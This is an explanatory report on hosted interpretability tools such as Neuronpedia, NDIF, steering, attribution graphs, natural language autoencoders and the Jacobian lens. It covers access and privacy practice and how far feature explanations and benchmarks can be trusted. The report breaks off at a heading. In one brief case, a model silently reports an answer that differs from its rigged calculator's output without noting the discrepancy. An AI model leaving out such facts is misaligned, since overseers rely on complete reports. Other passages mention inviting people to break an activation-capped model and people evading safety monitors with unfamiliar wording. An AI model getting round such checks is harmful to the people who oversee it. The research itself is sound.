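People also have reasons to give such tokens to websites. For example, Interp-engine comes with a tool that works out which graphics processor a model needs, and it can check private models if the user enters a Hugging Face token. It is safer to use a token that can read only that model and to revoke it afterwards.

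The graph server uploads files to S3 without having the S3 key. The web application, which has the key, creates a signed link that permits the upload of one particular file and sends it to the graph server along with the prompt. If the graph server's settings leaked, they would not include the S3 key.

### One instance for a university group

Suppose five people at a university and a colleague from another university want to share a copy of Neuronpedia. One of the five runs the computers, a postdoctoral researcher trains SAEs, a doctoral student analyses features in Python, and two master's students browse features and steer models. The colleague wants to look at the results.

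The simplest arrangement would be to put all the keys in a shared document. Everyone would then have every key's permissions and could make changes by accident. A mistake in the doctoral student's script could overwrite the explanations the master's students were reading. When a student left, the group would have to replace every key.

Most of the group don't need these keys. The web application has the database login, the server secrets and the OpenAI key, and uses them when a member clicks a button. Members who work in a browser need only an account on the group's site.

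| Member | Work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | runs the servers and imports data | all server keys, stored on the server, and the administration page |
| Postdoctoral researcher | trains SAEs and publishes the weights | an account, and a personal Hugging Face token that can write to one project |
| Doctoral student | analyses thousands of features in Python | an account, and a read-only database login for features, activations and explanations |
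| Two master's students | browse, test and steer | an account each |
| Outside colleague | looks at the results | a temporary account |

The doctoral student's login gives no access to the tables of user accounts and saved searches. She doesn't need them, and if the login leaked, it would expose only data about features. Nobody else uses her login, so the administrator can cancel it when she leaves without interrupting anyone else's work.

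The group should have a separate OpenAI key with a low spending limit. Search by meaning sends OpenAI only a few words at a time, so a small limit would cover the group's normal use. The Hugging Face token for Gemma should belong to someone who will stay in the group. If it belonged to a master's student who closed her account after graduating, the server could no longer download the model.

Even with these measures, the site would not be completely private. Every search by meaning goes to OpenAI, so members who study something confidential should not type it into the search box. Attribution graphs are a bigger problem, because Neuronpedia's instructions for storing them on S3 call for a storage area that anyone can read, and a graph file contains the prompt. For unpublished work, the administrator can have the graph server return the file directly instead.

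The postdoctoral researcher has the hardest problem. Lin promised in the announcement that people could load their own SAEs into a copy of the site and keep it private. But under the April 2026 instructions, the files for a new SAE first go into Neuronpedia's global storage, and the group's copy imports them from there. Lin describes that storage as public, so anyone with a copy of the site can import its contents. A group that follows the instructions would therefore publish its SAE's example texts and explanations before it could browse them. The code is open, so the group could write a program to load the files directly into its database, but this takes time and a good knowledge of how the database is organised.

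### Who can write to the shared data

Anyone with an account on the public site can vote on explanations, add new ones and upload vectors for steering. Only the maintainers can add whole sets of features, because this requires putting files into the global storage.

This lets the maintainers look at a large contribution before others build on it. A script that wrote plausible but wrong labels for a million features could do far more damage than one careless visitor, especially since the labels would spread to other people's copies. But it also limits how quickly the shared data can grow, because it depends on a few people's time, which was the bottleneck Lin hoped to remove by opening the code. In April 2026, the project's list of unfinished tasks still included making it easier to generate and upload data.

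Large contributions do reach the platform. In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia advertised 1.3 million community explanations on its home page, 130 times as many as players had submitted to the original game. Writing that many by hand at one a minute would take two and a half years without a break, so most were almost certainly written by language models and uploaded in bulk.

Neuronpedia may show a contributor's public username next to a vote or an explanation, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one of the explanations on the page for a Gemma 2 27B feature that responds to the word "database", and the page shows the username of the visitor who "triggered" it beside the model's name. The visitor deserves credit for triggering the explanation, but the username is not evidence that a person checked it.

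Neuronpedia contributors can change their username at any time, but to delete their data they have to write from the email address they registered with. Researchers can export contributions with email and IP addresses removed. An explanation can therefore remain in other people's existing exports after its author deletes it from the site.

The terms forbid spam and attempts to manipulate the voting. Neuronpedia has no formal bug bounty programme, but it tries to pay people who report more serious security problems.

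### Saved searches and other people's conversations

When a visitor searches with a text or steers a model, Neuronpedia saves the input and results in its database so that it can show them again without using a graphics processor. Otherwise, each reload would take about ten more seconds, or much longer at busy times. Neuronpedia doesn't save one-off tests of a single feature, because they take so little computing.

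Other visitors can see one of these saved searches only if its owner shares the link. However, the platform's operators could read the results, because they are stored in the operators' database. If a group runs its own copy, the administrator could also read what the master's students searched for. Visitors should therefore not paste in a patient's record or a confidential email, even if they never share the link.

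The policy dates from January 2025, before the code became public and before the site had attribution graphs or natural language autoencoders. It lists text searches and steering as examples of what the site saves, so it gives users of the newer tools little guidance.

The database also contains text by people who may never have heard of Neuronpedia. For Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia lists the source of the sample as "lmsys + oasst1". LMSYS is a collection of conversations that members of the public had with chatbots, and oasst1 is a set that volunteers wrote to help train an open-source assistant. The example texts on a page built from this sample may therefore include what someone typed to a chatbot.

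Neuronpedia can make personal details in the conversations much easier to find, although researchers already had access to the conversations before the site used them. Suppose an SAE has a feature for home addresses. Without the site, somebody who wanted addresses would have to search the whole sample. With it, they could find the feature by searching the explanations, then open its page to see the texts on which it was most active. Those texts are likely to be the ones with the clearest addresses. This method becomes more efficient as the SAE and its explanations improve.

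People whose messages appear on feature pages also have less control than Neuronpedia's users. The policy covers contributions from account holders, who can request deletion by writing from their registered address. Someone who recognises their own message may have no account, and would have to write to the maintainers without knowing whether they would remove it. Even if they did, the text would remain in the original dataset and in copies of the database.

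An MIT licence on the data also probably can't cover these texts. Decode can license what it produced itself, such as the measured strengths, but not text whose rights belong to the author of a chat message or web page. Anyone who wants to republish the example texts, rather than just study them, has to check the terms of the datasets they came from.

A group that builds its own feature pages can avoid much of this by choosing which text to sample. It could use public-domain books or text it has permission to reprint, but a feature that responds to how people talk to chatbots might then have no examples. As a compromise, the group could measure how often features fire on real conversations but show visitors only examples from text it is free to publish.

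## Running experiments on remote models, 2025 to 2026

A feature page shows which texts activate a feature. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and see what happens to the output. People without a graphics processor can do this on someone else's server, either by choosing from the experiments a website offers or by sending in their own code.

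### Steering from a browser

To steer a model on Neuronpedia, a visitor picks a feature, a strength and a prompt. The server runs the model up to the layer the feature came from, changes the activation and lets the later layers continue from there:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the feature.

In the earlier two-number example, the French direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the output rows were (1, 1) for "le" and (−1, −0.5) for "the". Suppose the model is writing in English and its final activation is (−2, 1). If it can choose only between these two tokens, steering has the following effect:

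| Strength α | New activation | Score of "le" | Score of "the" | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1.5 | 92% |
| 1 | (−1.4, 1.8) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 3 | (−0.2, 3.4) | 3.2 | −1.5 | 1% |

At strength 1, "the" is still the more likely word, so a visitor who tried only that strength could easily conclude the feature does nothing. At very high strengths, real models tend to produce nonsense because the later layers receive activations unlike those in training. Finding a useful range takes a few tries. Neuronpedia also lets visitors set the random seed, which makes it easier to distinguish the effect of steering from chance.

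Goodfire's interface for Llama 3 8B let visitors change a feature's value directly. An SAE reconstructs the model's activation x imperfectly, so x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the part it misses. The interface changed x̂ and then added the same ε back. Raising a feature from 2 to 7 therefore added 5 times the feature's direction to x and changed nothing else in x.

Goodfire found that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It guessed that the model computes some features partly in layers after the SAE, so the SAE captures only part of them and steering leaves the rest unchanged. Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than causing it, because SAEs often contain several features that respond to much the same text. Strengthening one was usually enough to start a behaviour, but stopping it often meant turning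 down more than one. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

A newer variant, activation capping, changes the activation only when it passes a limit in a chosen direction. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a demo that lets visitors compare a normal Llama 70B with one capped to keep it in its role as an assistant. They invited people to try to make the capped model misbehave and said it was not unbreakable.

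### From Dallas to Austin in an attribution graph

Steering tests a feature that the researcher already suspects is involved in an answer. An attribution graph helps find such features by tracing one answer back through the features that led to it. In one of Neuronpedia's examples, Gemma 2 2B is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It should answer "Austin". It might work out "Texas" first, or it might just have learned that Dallas and Austin often appear together.

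The software first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, which approximate the MLPs' outputs using sparse features. It adds a correction for each error the transcoders make, and the graph shows these corrections as unexplained "error nodes". It also holds fixed how much each token draws on the others. A feature's influence on a later feature is then its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The numbers below are made up, and a real graph has far more rows.

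| From | To | Strength × weight | Influence | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 6 × 0.6 | 3.6 | 90% |
| the word "the" | Texas | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Texas | say "Austin" | 4 × 0.75 | 3.0 | 60% |
| capital cities | say "Austin" | 5 × 0.4 | 2.0 | 40% |
| say "Austin" | output "Austin" | 5 × 1.6 | 8.0 | 80% |
| Texas | output "Austin" | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 20% |

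The next step is to work backwards from the output. Texas contributes 20% directly and 60% of the 80% that passes through the "say 'Austin'" feature, for a total of 68%. Dallas accounts for 90% of that, or about 61%. The word "the" accounts for less than 7%, so a pruning rule that drops everything below 10% would remove it. Visitors can adjust the pruning on Neuronpedia. Heavier pruning makes the graph easier to read but can remove a step that matters.

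The researcher then groups features that seem to do the same job. A real graph might have one feature for Texan cities and another for Texan politics, and she could put both in a group called "Texas". She chooses the groups herself, relying partly on the features' explanations, so a bad explanation can lead her to group features wrongly.

Features near the output are especially hard to label because many of them are about the next word. In Lin's 2025 example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the older method and labeled one feature "citation numbers", but in the feature's top examples, the token after the strongest activation was always "8". Neuronpedia's newer method, which shows the explaining model those following tokens, produced the label "say 8". Lin ran this method on the last ten layers of Gemma 2 2B's transcoders for use in the graphs.

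The final step is to test the graph on the original model. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, turning off the Texas group and adding features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the answer stays "Austin", the graph is wrong or incomplete.

This test is necessary because a transcoder learns to copy an MLP's output, and there may be several ways to compute the same output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, which different algorithms can do with identical results. A graph can therefore describe the transcoders correctly but still be wrong about the model.

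Generating a graph on Neuronpedia takes a few seconds, and researchers who use other software can upload their graphs in the same format. At first, visitors could make graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues report that by January 2026 the circuit tracer also worked with Gemma 3 and could handle any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if someone wrote a short list matching the model's parts to the names the tool uses. A user still needs transcoders for that model, and these are much harder to obtain.

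### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs of text, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes this loss small:

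L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but a plain copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The verbalizer then generated descriptions and was rewarded for those that led to better reconstructions. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

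The text can also be used for steering. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference, Δ:

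h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α is relative to the length of the activation, so α = 0.5 adds a change half as long as the activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some other answers were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a second test, the team asked Claude for an odd number, but Claude could see that even numbers earned a reward. When the team edited the text to say that even numbers would be penalised, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. This is better evidence than the mouse example because the edit didn't contain the answer.

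The main weakness is confabulation, meaning that the text contains false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's text included the name of a particular chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Such errors were common and didn't become much rarer with training. This is unsurprising, since the loss rewards text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the text is true.

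Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. All these findings concern statements about the input, which readers can check against the passage, but they can't check statements about what the model is thinking in the same way.

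*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a blog post about Qwen 3.6 27B, also found that most of the names in the texts were false. Adding a reward for names that occur in the input made the texts more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. However, the reward counted only exact matches, and the post covers just one model.

It is safer to use an NLA to come up with hypotheses and another method to test them. In one of the team's cases, a rigged calculator returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

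NLAs also need a lot of memory. For Gemma 3 27B, the model and the verbalizer each need about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The reconstructor for layer 41 uses only about two-thirds of the model's layers, or about 36 GB, which brings the total to 144 GB. For Llama 3.3 70B, the total is over 370 GB. Neuronpedia reported that a smaller NLA, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but the site's team couldn't reproduce the poetry result with it.

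Lin and Chanin also gave the verbalizer a feature's direction instead of an activation, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable explanation of the feature. This could be cheaper than using a leading commercial model, but they don't know why it works and warn readers not to rely on it yet.

### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words instead of paragraphs. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It improves on an older technique, the logit lens, which applies the model's output rows directly to an activation in the middle of the model. Feature pages calculate promoted tokens the same way, using a feature's direction in place of the activation. The logit lens often fails in early layers, which may store the same information in a different arrangement.

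To correct for this, the team measured how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, then averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J_ℓ, for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of each word in the vocabulary is then

score = W_U J_ℓ h

where W_U contains the output rows. Suppose an early layer stores French as (−4, 3). Using the same output rows as before, the logit lens gives "le" a score of −1 and "the" a score of 2.5, so it gets the language wrong. If J_ℓ turns (−4, 3) into (3, 4), the scores become 7 and −5, and "le" comes first.

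An activation might make the model say "spider" on one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over many contexts instead identifies directions that tend to make the model say the word at some point. In Neuronpedia's example, someone asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly, and "spiders" is at the top of the list, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

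A visitor can then swap two words, which exchanges the activation's values along their two directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Swapping "spiders" with "ants" should change the answer from eight to six. It is easy to make the swap too strong on small models, and Neuronpedia found that swapping at fewer layers worked better.

The lens is much smaller than a set of SAEs. For Gemma 3 27B, it has one table of 5,376 × 5,376 numbers for each of the 62 layers. That is about 1.8 billion numbers in total, roughly 1% of the parameters in a set with one large SAE for each layer. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a community demo, about 100 prompts are enough to make a first version of a lens, though this requires a graphics processor. In July 2026, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

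The basic lens has a serious limit: it can find only concepts that fit into a single token, which excludes most people's full names. Its lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that its team reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which is useful evidence from outside Anthropic but covers only one model.

### How much a visitor can run

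All these tools share the same graphics processors. In May 2026, Neuronpedia's default limit for NLAs was 120 explanation requests an hour per user, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour, explaining 100,000 tokens would take about 52 hours. A program that sent only one token per request would need about 35 days.

Whether this is enough depends on the study. To check for recurring statements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the last ten tokens of each text. Ten tokens fit in one request, so a user could check 120 texts an hour. For another experiment, they sampled 50 random tokens from each conversation. A user could process 30 conversations an hour if a request can combine tokens from different places, but only about two if every token needs its own request.

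People can ask for a higher limit by email. When Lin introduced higher limits for other tools in 2025, he gave them to individual researchers free for a set period.

The limits may have risen since May. In August 2026 Lin wrote that interp-engine, the program that now runs the site's models, was fast enough to allow higher limits, larger models and longer texts, but he gave no new figures. He reports that a Jacobian lens run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished about seven times faster than with Transformers and gave the same output. Interp-engine is faster partly because it is built on vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models to many people at once. Ordinary vLLM gives access only to the activations that pass from layer to layer, so Lin's team had to add access to activations elsewhere in the model.

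The speed figures come from the developer, but the benchmark results and the scripts for comparing interp-engine with other programs are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the comparisons. If two programs agree, they compute the same activations, but a lens or an NLA could still misinterpret them.

### Sending code to the model

Visitors to Neuronpedia can run only the experiments built into the site. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service, lets users write their own. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, and Northeastern University runs it with a computing centre at the University of Illinois.

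Users write their experiments in Python with nnsight, an open-source library. For example, an experiment can add 8 times a certain direction to the activation after layer 20, then return the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The library sends these instructions to NDIF instead of running them on the user's computer. NDIF carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the user asked to keep.

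Sending the code to the model makes sense because activations are large. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192. For 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens, the activations after every layer would take up about 655 GB at 16 bits per number. The two probabilities for each prompt would fit in a few kilobytes.

*NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes how several users can share one copy of a model, which stays loaded between experiments. An experiment may take only a fraction of a second, but on an ordinary university cluster each researcher would have to reserve several graphics processors and wait for the model to load. The same code also runs locally, so a student can debug it on GPT-2 Small before using the shared machines.

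This makes NDIF better suited to new methods. A researcher could copy an activation from one prompt into another, or train a small classifier on activations to detect lies, without waiting for anyone to add the method to a web interface. But she has to know Python and find her own directions to steer with, since nnsight doesn't come with a catalogue of explained features. She might well look up a feature on Neuronpedia, download its direction and test it on NDIF. For people who don't program, NDIF has a web application called Workbench.

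NDIF is free, but *The Fabric* limits its computing resources to people in education and research who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the guide to a tool that connects to NDIF, describes access as limited to users based in the United States. A researcher in Nairobi with a co-author in Boston should qualify under NDIF's own rule. Without a US collaborator, she can still use nnsight on her own hardware, or use Neuronpedia, which has no such rule.

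The choice of models is another limit. Like Neuronpedia, NDIF can give access to the internals of only those models whose weights it has. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds gpt-oss-20b, the older GPT-J and an image generator. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, takes up about 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is too large for most university groups to run themselves. Users can also load other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during a model's training. In autumn 2025, NDIF was still testing this with people who had applied for a pilot programme.

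The two services are connected. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was using nnsight to run gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, but by the end of August it had moved its production work to interp-engine.

### What remains when a service closes

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 announcement saying it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The weights it released for Llama 3.3 70B belong to a different SAE with different features, so nobody can use them to repeat an experiment from the Llama 3 8B interface.

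Even a careful record of a steering experiment may be incomplete. Goodfire scaled steering strengths to the highest value each feature had reached in Goodfire's own collection of examples. On that scale, a reported strength of 0.5 means a value of 6 if the feature's maximum was 12, or 20 if it was 40, and readers can't tell which without the maximum. Researchers who steer through a website should therefore save the direction and the actual amount added, along with the layer, prompt, seed and full output.

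| Experiment | What a saved copy preserves | What needs a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature page | example texts, strengths and explanations | tests on new text |
| Steering | outputs and settings, if the researcher saved them | other prompts and strengths |
| Attribution graph | features and influences, with labels if included | changing the prompt, and interventions |
| NLA | the texts it wrote | explanations of other activations |
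| Jacobian lens | the word lists, and the lens itself if downloaded | other prompts, and swaps |

Since autumn 2025, Neuronpedia has let visitors download a graph together with its labels, which is useful because somebody may later replace the labels on the site. Saving the text is essential for an NLA because the verbalizer's words are chosen partly at random, so running it again on the same activation can produce a different description. Tools can also change while they remain available. In October 2026 Neuronpedia announced a revised Jacobian lens called J++, so researchers need to report which version they used.

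If Neuronpedia closed, researchers would be better off than Goodfire's users were, because they could download the code, the exports, most of the SAEs and Anthropic's NLAs, and use them on their own hardware. People without such hardware, whom the site was meant to help, would lose the most.

Neuronpedia has several backers but a small team. Its home page names Decode Research, Anthropic, the funding platform Manifund, and three grant-makers: Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and AISTOF. Decode also asks the public for donations. In June 2025, when the site was receiving a record 100,000 API calls a day, Lin apologised for a backlog of code contributions that the team had not had time to review. In January 2026 the team was still finishing the feature pages for Gemma Scope 2, more than a month after Google released the weights.

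Anthropic funds Neuronpedia and is a major source of its new tools. Five of the nine releases featured on its home page in autumn 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. If the company lost interest, Neuronpedia could lose funding and new methods at the same time, though this doesn't show that Anthropic influences what the site hosts. NDIF depends on funding from a US government agency, whose budget can change from year to year.

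Both services also rely on Hugging Face, where developers publish most of the models and SAEs. If the company changed its terms or prices, existing downloads would still work, but a new copy of Neuronpedia would have trouble getting the weights. Neuronpedia keeps its own exports with Amazon, so they wouldn't disappear along with the weights. A research group that depends on a particular SAE can protect itself by saving the SAE and the matching version of the model.

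## How far hosted features and explanations can be trusted, in tests from 2024 to 2026

A saved feature page can mislead in three ways. Suppose a feature is labeled "references to tax law". The feature may not respond to tax law, or it may respond to tax law but the model may not use the feature. It may also exist only in this SAE, so that a second SAE trained on the same activations would contain nothing like it. Researchers have tested for all three problems, partly on SAEs that Neuronpedia hosts.

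### Scoring explanations with yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's simulation score, the correlation between predicted and real activations, takes too much compute to calculate for millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe EleutherAI's tests, which need less compute. They reason that an SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so an explanation mainly has to predict whether the feature is active.

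In **detection**, a language model reads the explanation and predicts which of a few short texts activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, the software marks some words in each text, and the language model decides whether the explanation fits the marked words. Half of the test texts activate the feature, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

In an invented example, a feature is active on the word "is", but only after "this". The explanation says just "the word 'is'".

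| Text | Feature | Detection answer | Marked word | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is needed for the update. | active | yes, right | is | fits, right |
| I think this is fine. | active | yes, right | is | fits, right |
| For now, this is allowed. | active | yes, right | is | fits, right |
| The road is closed today. | inactive | yes, wrong | road | doesn't fit, right |
| Her brother is a nurse. | inactive | yes, wrong | nurse | doesn't fit, right |
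| Prices fell in March. | inactive | no, right | fell | doesn't fit, right |

The explanation scores 4/6, or 0.67, on detection and a perfect 1 on fuzzing. It includes the right word but leaves out the context, and this omission lowers only the detection score. Paulo and colleagues found a similar real feature in Gemma 2 9B. Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing.

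They published median scores for several kinds of features and neurons:

| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons (the 32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
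| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

SAE features are clearly easier to explain than neurons. Human-written explanations of 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B, so better explainers may not raise the scores much. With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection costs only about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

An explanation with a detection score of 0.74 may still be poor at finding examples in normal text, where activating texts are much rarer than in the test. Suppose the scorer correctly identifies 74% of activating texts and wrongly accepts 26% of the others. If the feature is active in one text in 1,000, the scorer will accept about 260 of every 1,000 texts, and only about one in 350 of the accepted texts will activate the feature. An explanation that led the scorer to miss more activating texts but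 rarely accept a wrong one could get the same score and be far more useful for finding examples.

A feature can be meaningful even if its explanation scores poorly. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it, and its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore also scored some explanations by how well they predicted the effect of strengthening the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones.

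### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

Many explanations on Neuronpedia come from methods that show the explaining model only a feature's strongest activations. These methods can miss part of what a feature responds to, as with feature 209 in the 131,000-feature SAE for layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. When Llama 3.1 70B was given only the top examples, it produced an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, in settings from chemistry to data processing. When it was given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, its explanation also included "buff", "buffs" and the television heroine Buffy.

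The narrower explanation scored 0.74 on detection and the fuller one 0.93. In the usual test of 100 activating and 100 other texts, those scores mean 148 and 186 correct answers. If all the errors were missed activations, only 48 of the 100 activating texts would have been identified using the narrower explanation.

Showing weaker examples can also make an explanation worse. Feature 293 in layer 32 is active on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and an explanation based on its top examples scored 0.89 on both tests. When given examples from the whole range, the explaining model missed the pattern and wrote a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. A label that vague is a warning sign, but the feature itself may still be clear.

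The choice of examples makes little difference on average. The median detection score was 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with examples from every tenth of the range. But a visitor reads one page at a time and can't tell from the label which kind of mistake it contains. Scoring the label only on strong activations would hide the mistake, because the explanation and the test would leave out the same texts.

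### How stable is one feature's score?

Some pages show a score next to the explanation. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores stay the same when researchers make different but equally reasonable choices. They scored explanations for features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated reliability as

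reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. A value near 0 means that the differences between features are mostly noise. By the usual standard, values below 0.5 are poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
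| Random draw of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Explaining model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Drawing different examples from the same collection was enough to change how features ranked by detection score. The ten or twenty highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance. Some variation between text collections is legitimate, because a feature for computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. But the scores also differed between two general collections of web text.

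Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Paulo and colleagues compared medians, which explains why they found that the choice of text hardly mattered. Scores can therefore help describe an SAE as a whole even when they are nearly useless for choosing between two of its features.

The two teams disagree more seriously about fuzzing. In the EleutherAI study, fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other score, with a rank correlation of 0.69. van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were so unstable, even when only the wording of the explanation changed, that they advise against using fuzzing alone. They tested about 250 features per experiment and used only one scoring model, Gemini Flash, so other scorers may be more stable. Until someone shows this, a fuzzing score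 from a single run is weak evidence about the quality of a particular label.

### What SAEBench measures

Even a perfect explanation of a feature would not show whether the feature captures something the model uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined several tests of this into a standard set. The tests cover reconstruction, automated interpretation, feature absorption (a fault described below), the removal of knowledge from a model, and several ways of finding or changing a concept through its features. Lin built a browser for the results on Neuronpedia.

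In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the tests. He helped build SAEBench and works at Decode Research, so he was partly checking his own work. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, with 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. He also calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a real difference.

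| Test | Task | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | sort texts, by language for example, using the single best feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | the same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | predict from an explanation whether a feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
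| Spurious correlation removal | remove a classifier's bias by turning off 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | damage one classifier but not related ones by turning off 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In RAVEL, for example, the tester replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

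When the last two tests in the table turned off 500 features, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. This is a more serious problem than noise, and Chanin recommends using neither test. Even the better tests are poor at distinguishing SAEs that are nearly the same. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

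SAEBench can help a visitor avoid a bad SAE, but a gap of 0.02 on the original sparse probing test is no reason to prefer one release to another. SAEBench scores describe whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the feature on a particular page is reliable.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. Testing whether SAEs are useful also requires comparing them with other methods that do the same job. For detecting a concept, the usual alternative is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training a probe requires labelled examples, as does choosing the right SAE feature.

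In 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). Linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes on SAE features, especially on kinds of requests missing from the training examples. This matters for a safety monitor because people trying to evade it will try unfamiliar wording. The result contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

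In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have an advantage where ordinary probes should struggle: with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. Van der Ben and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SAEs don't consistently beat simpler methods.

Someone who doesn't know what to look for can still browse feature pages for ideas, whereas a probe can find only what its user already has examples of. But a researcher who wants to detect something specific should also train a linear probe, and use the feature only if it does at least as well as the probe.

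### Feature absorption

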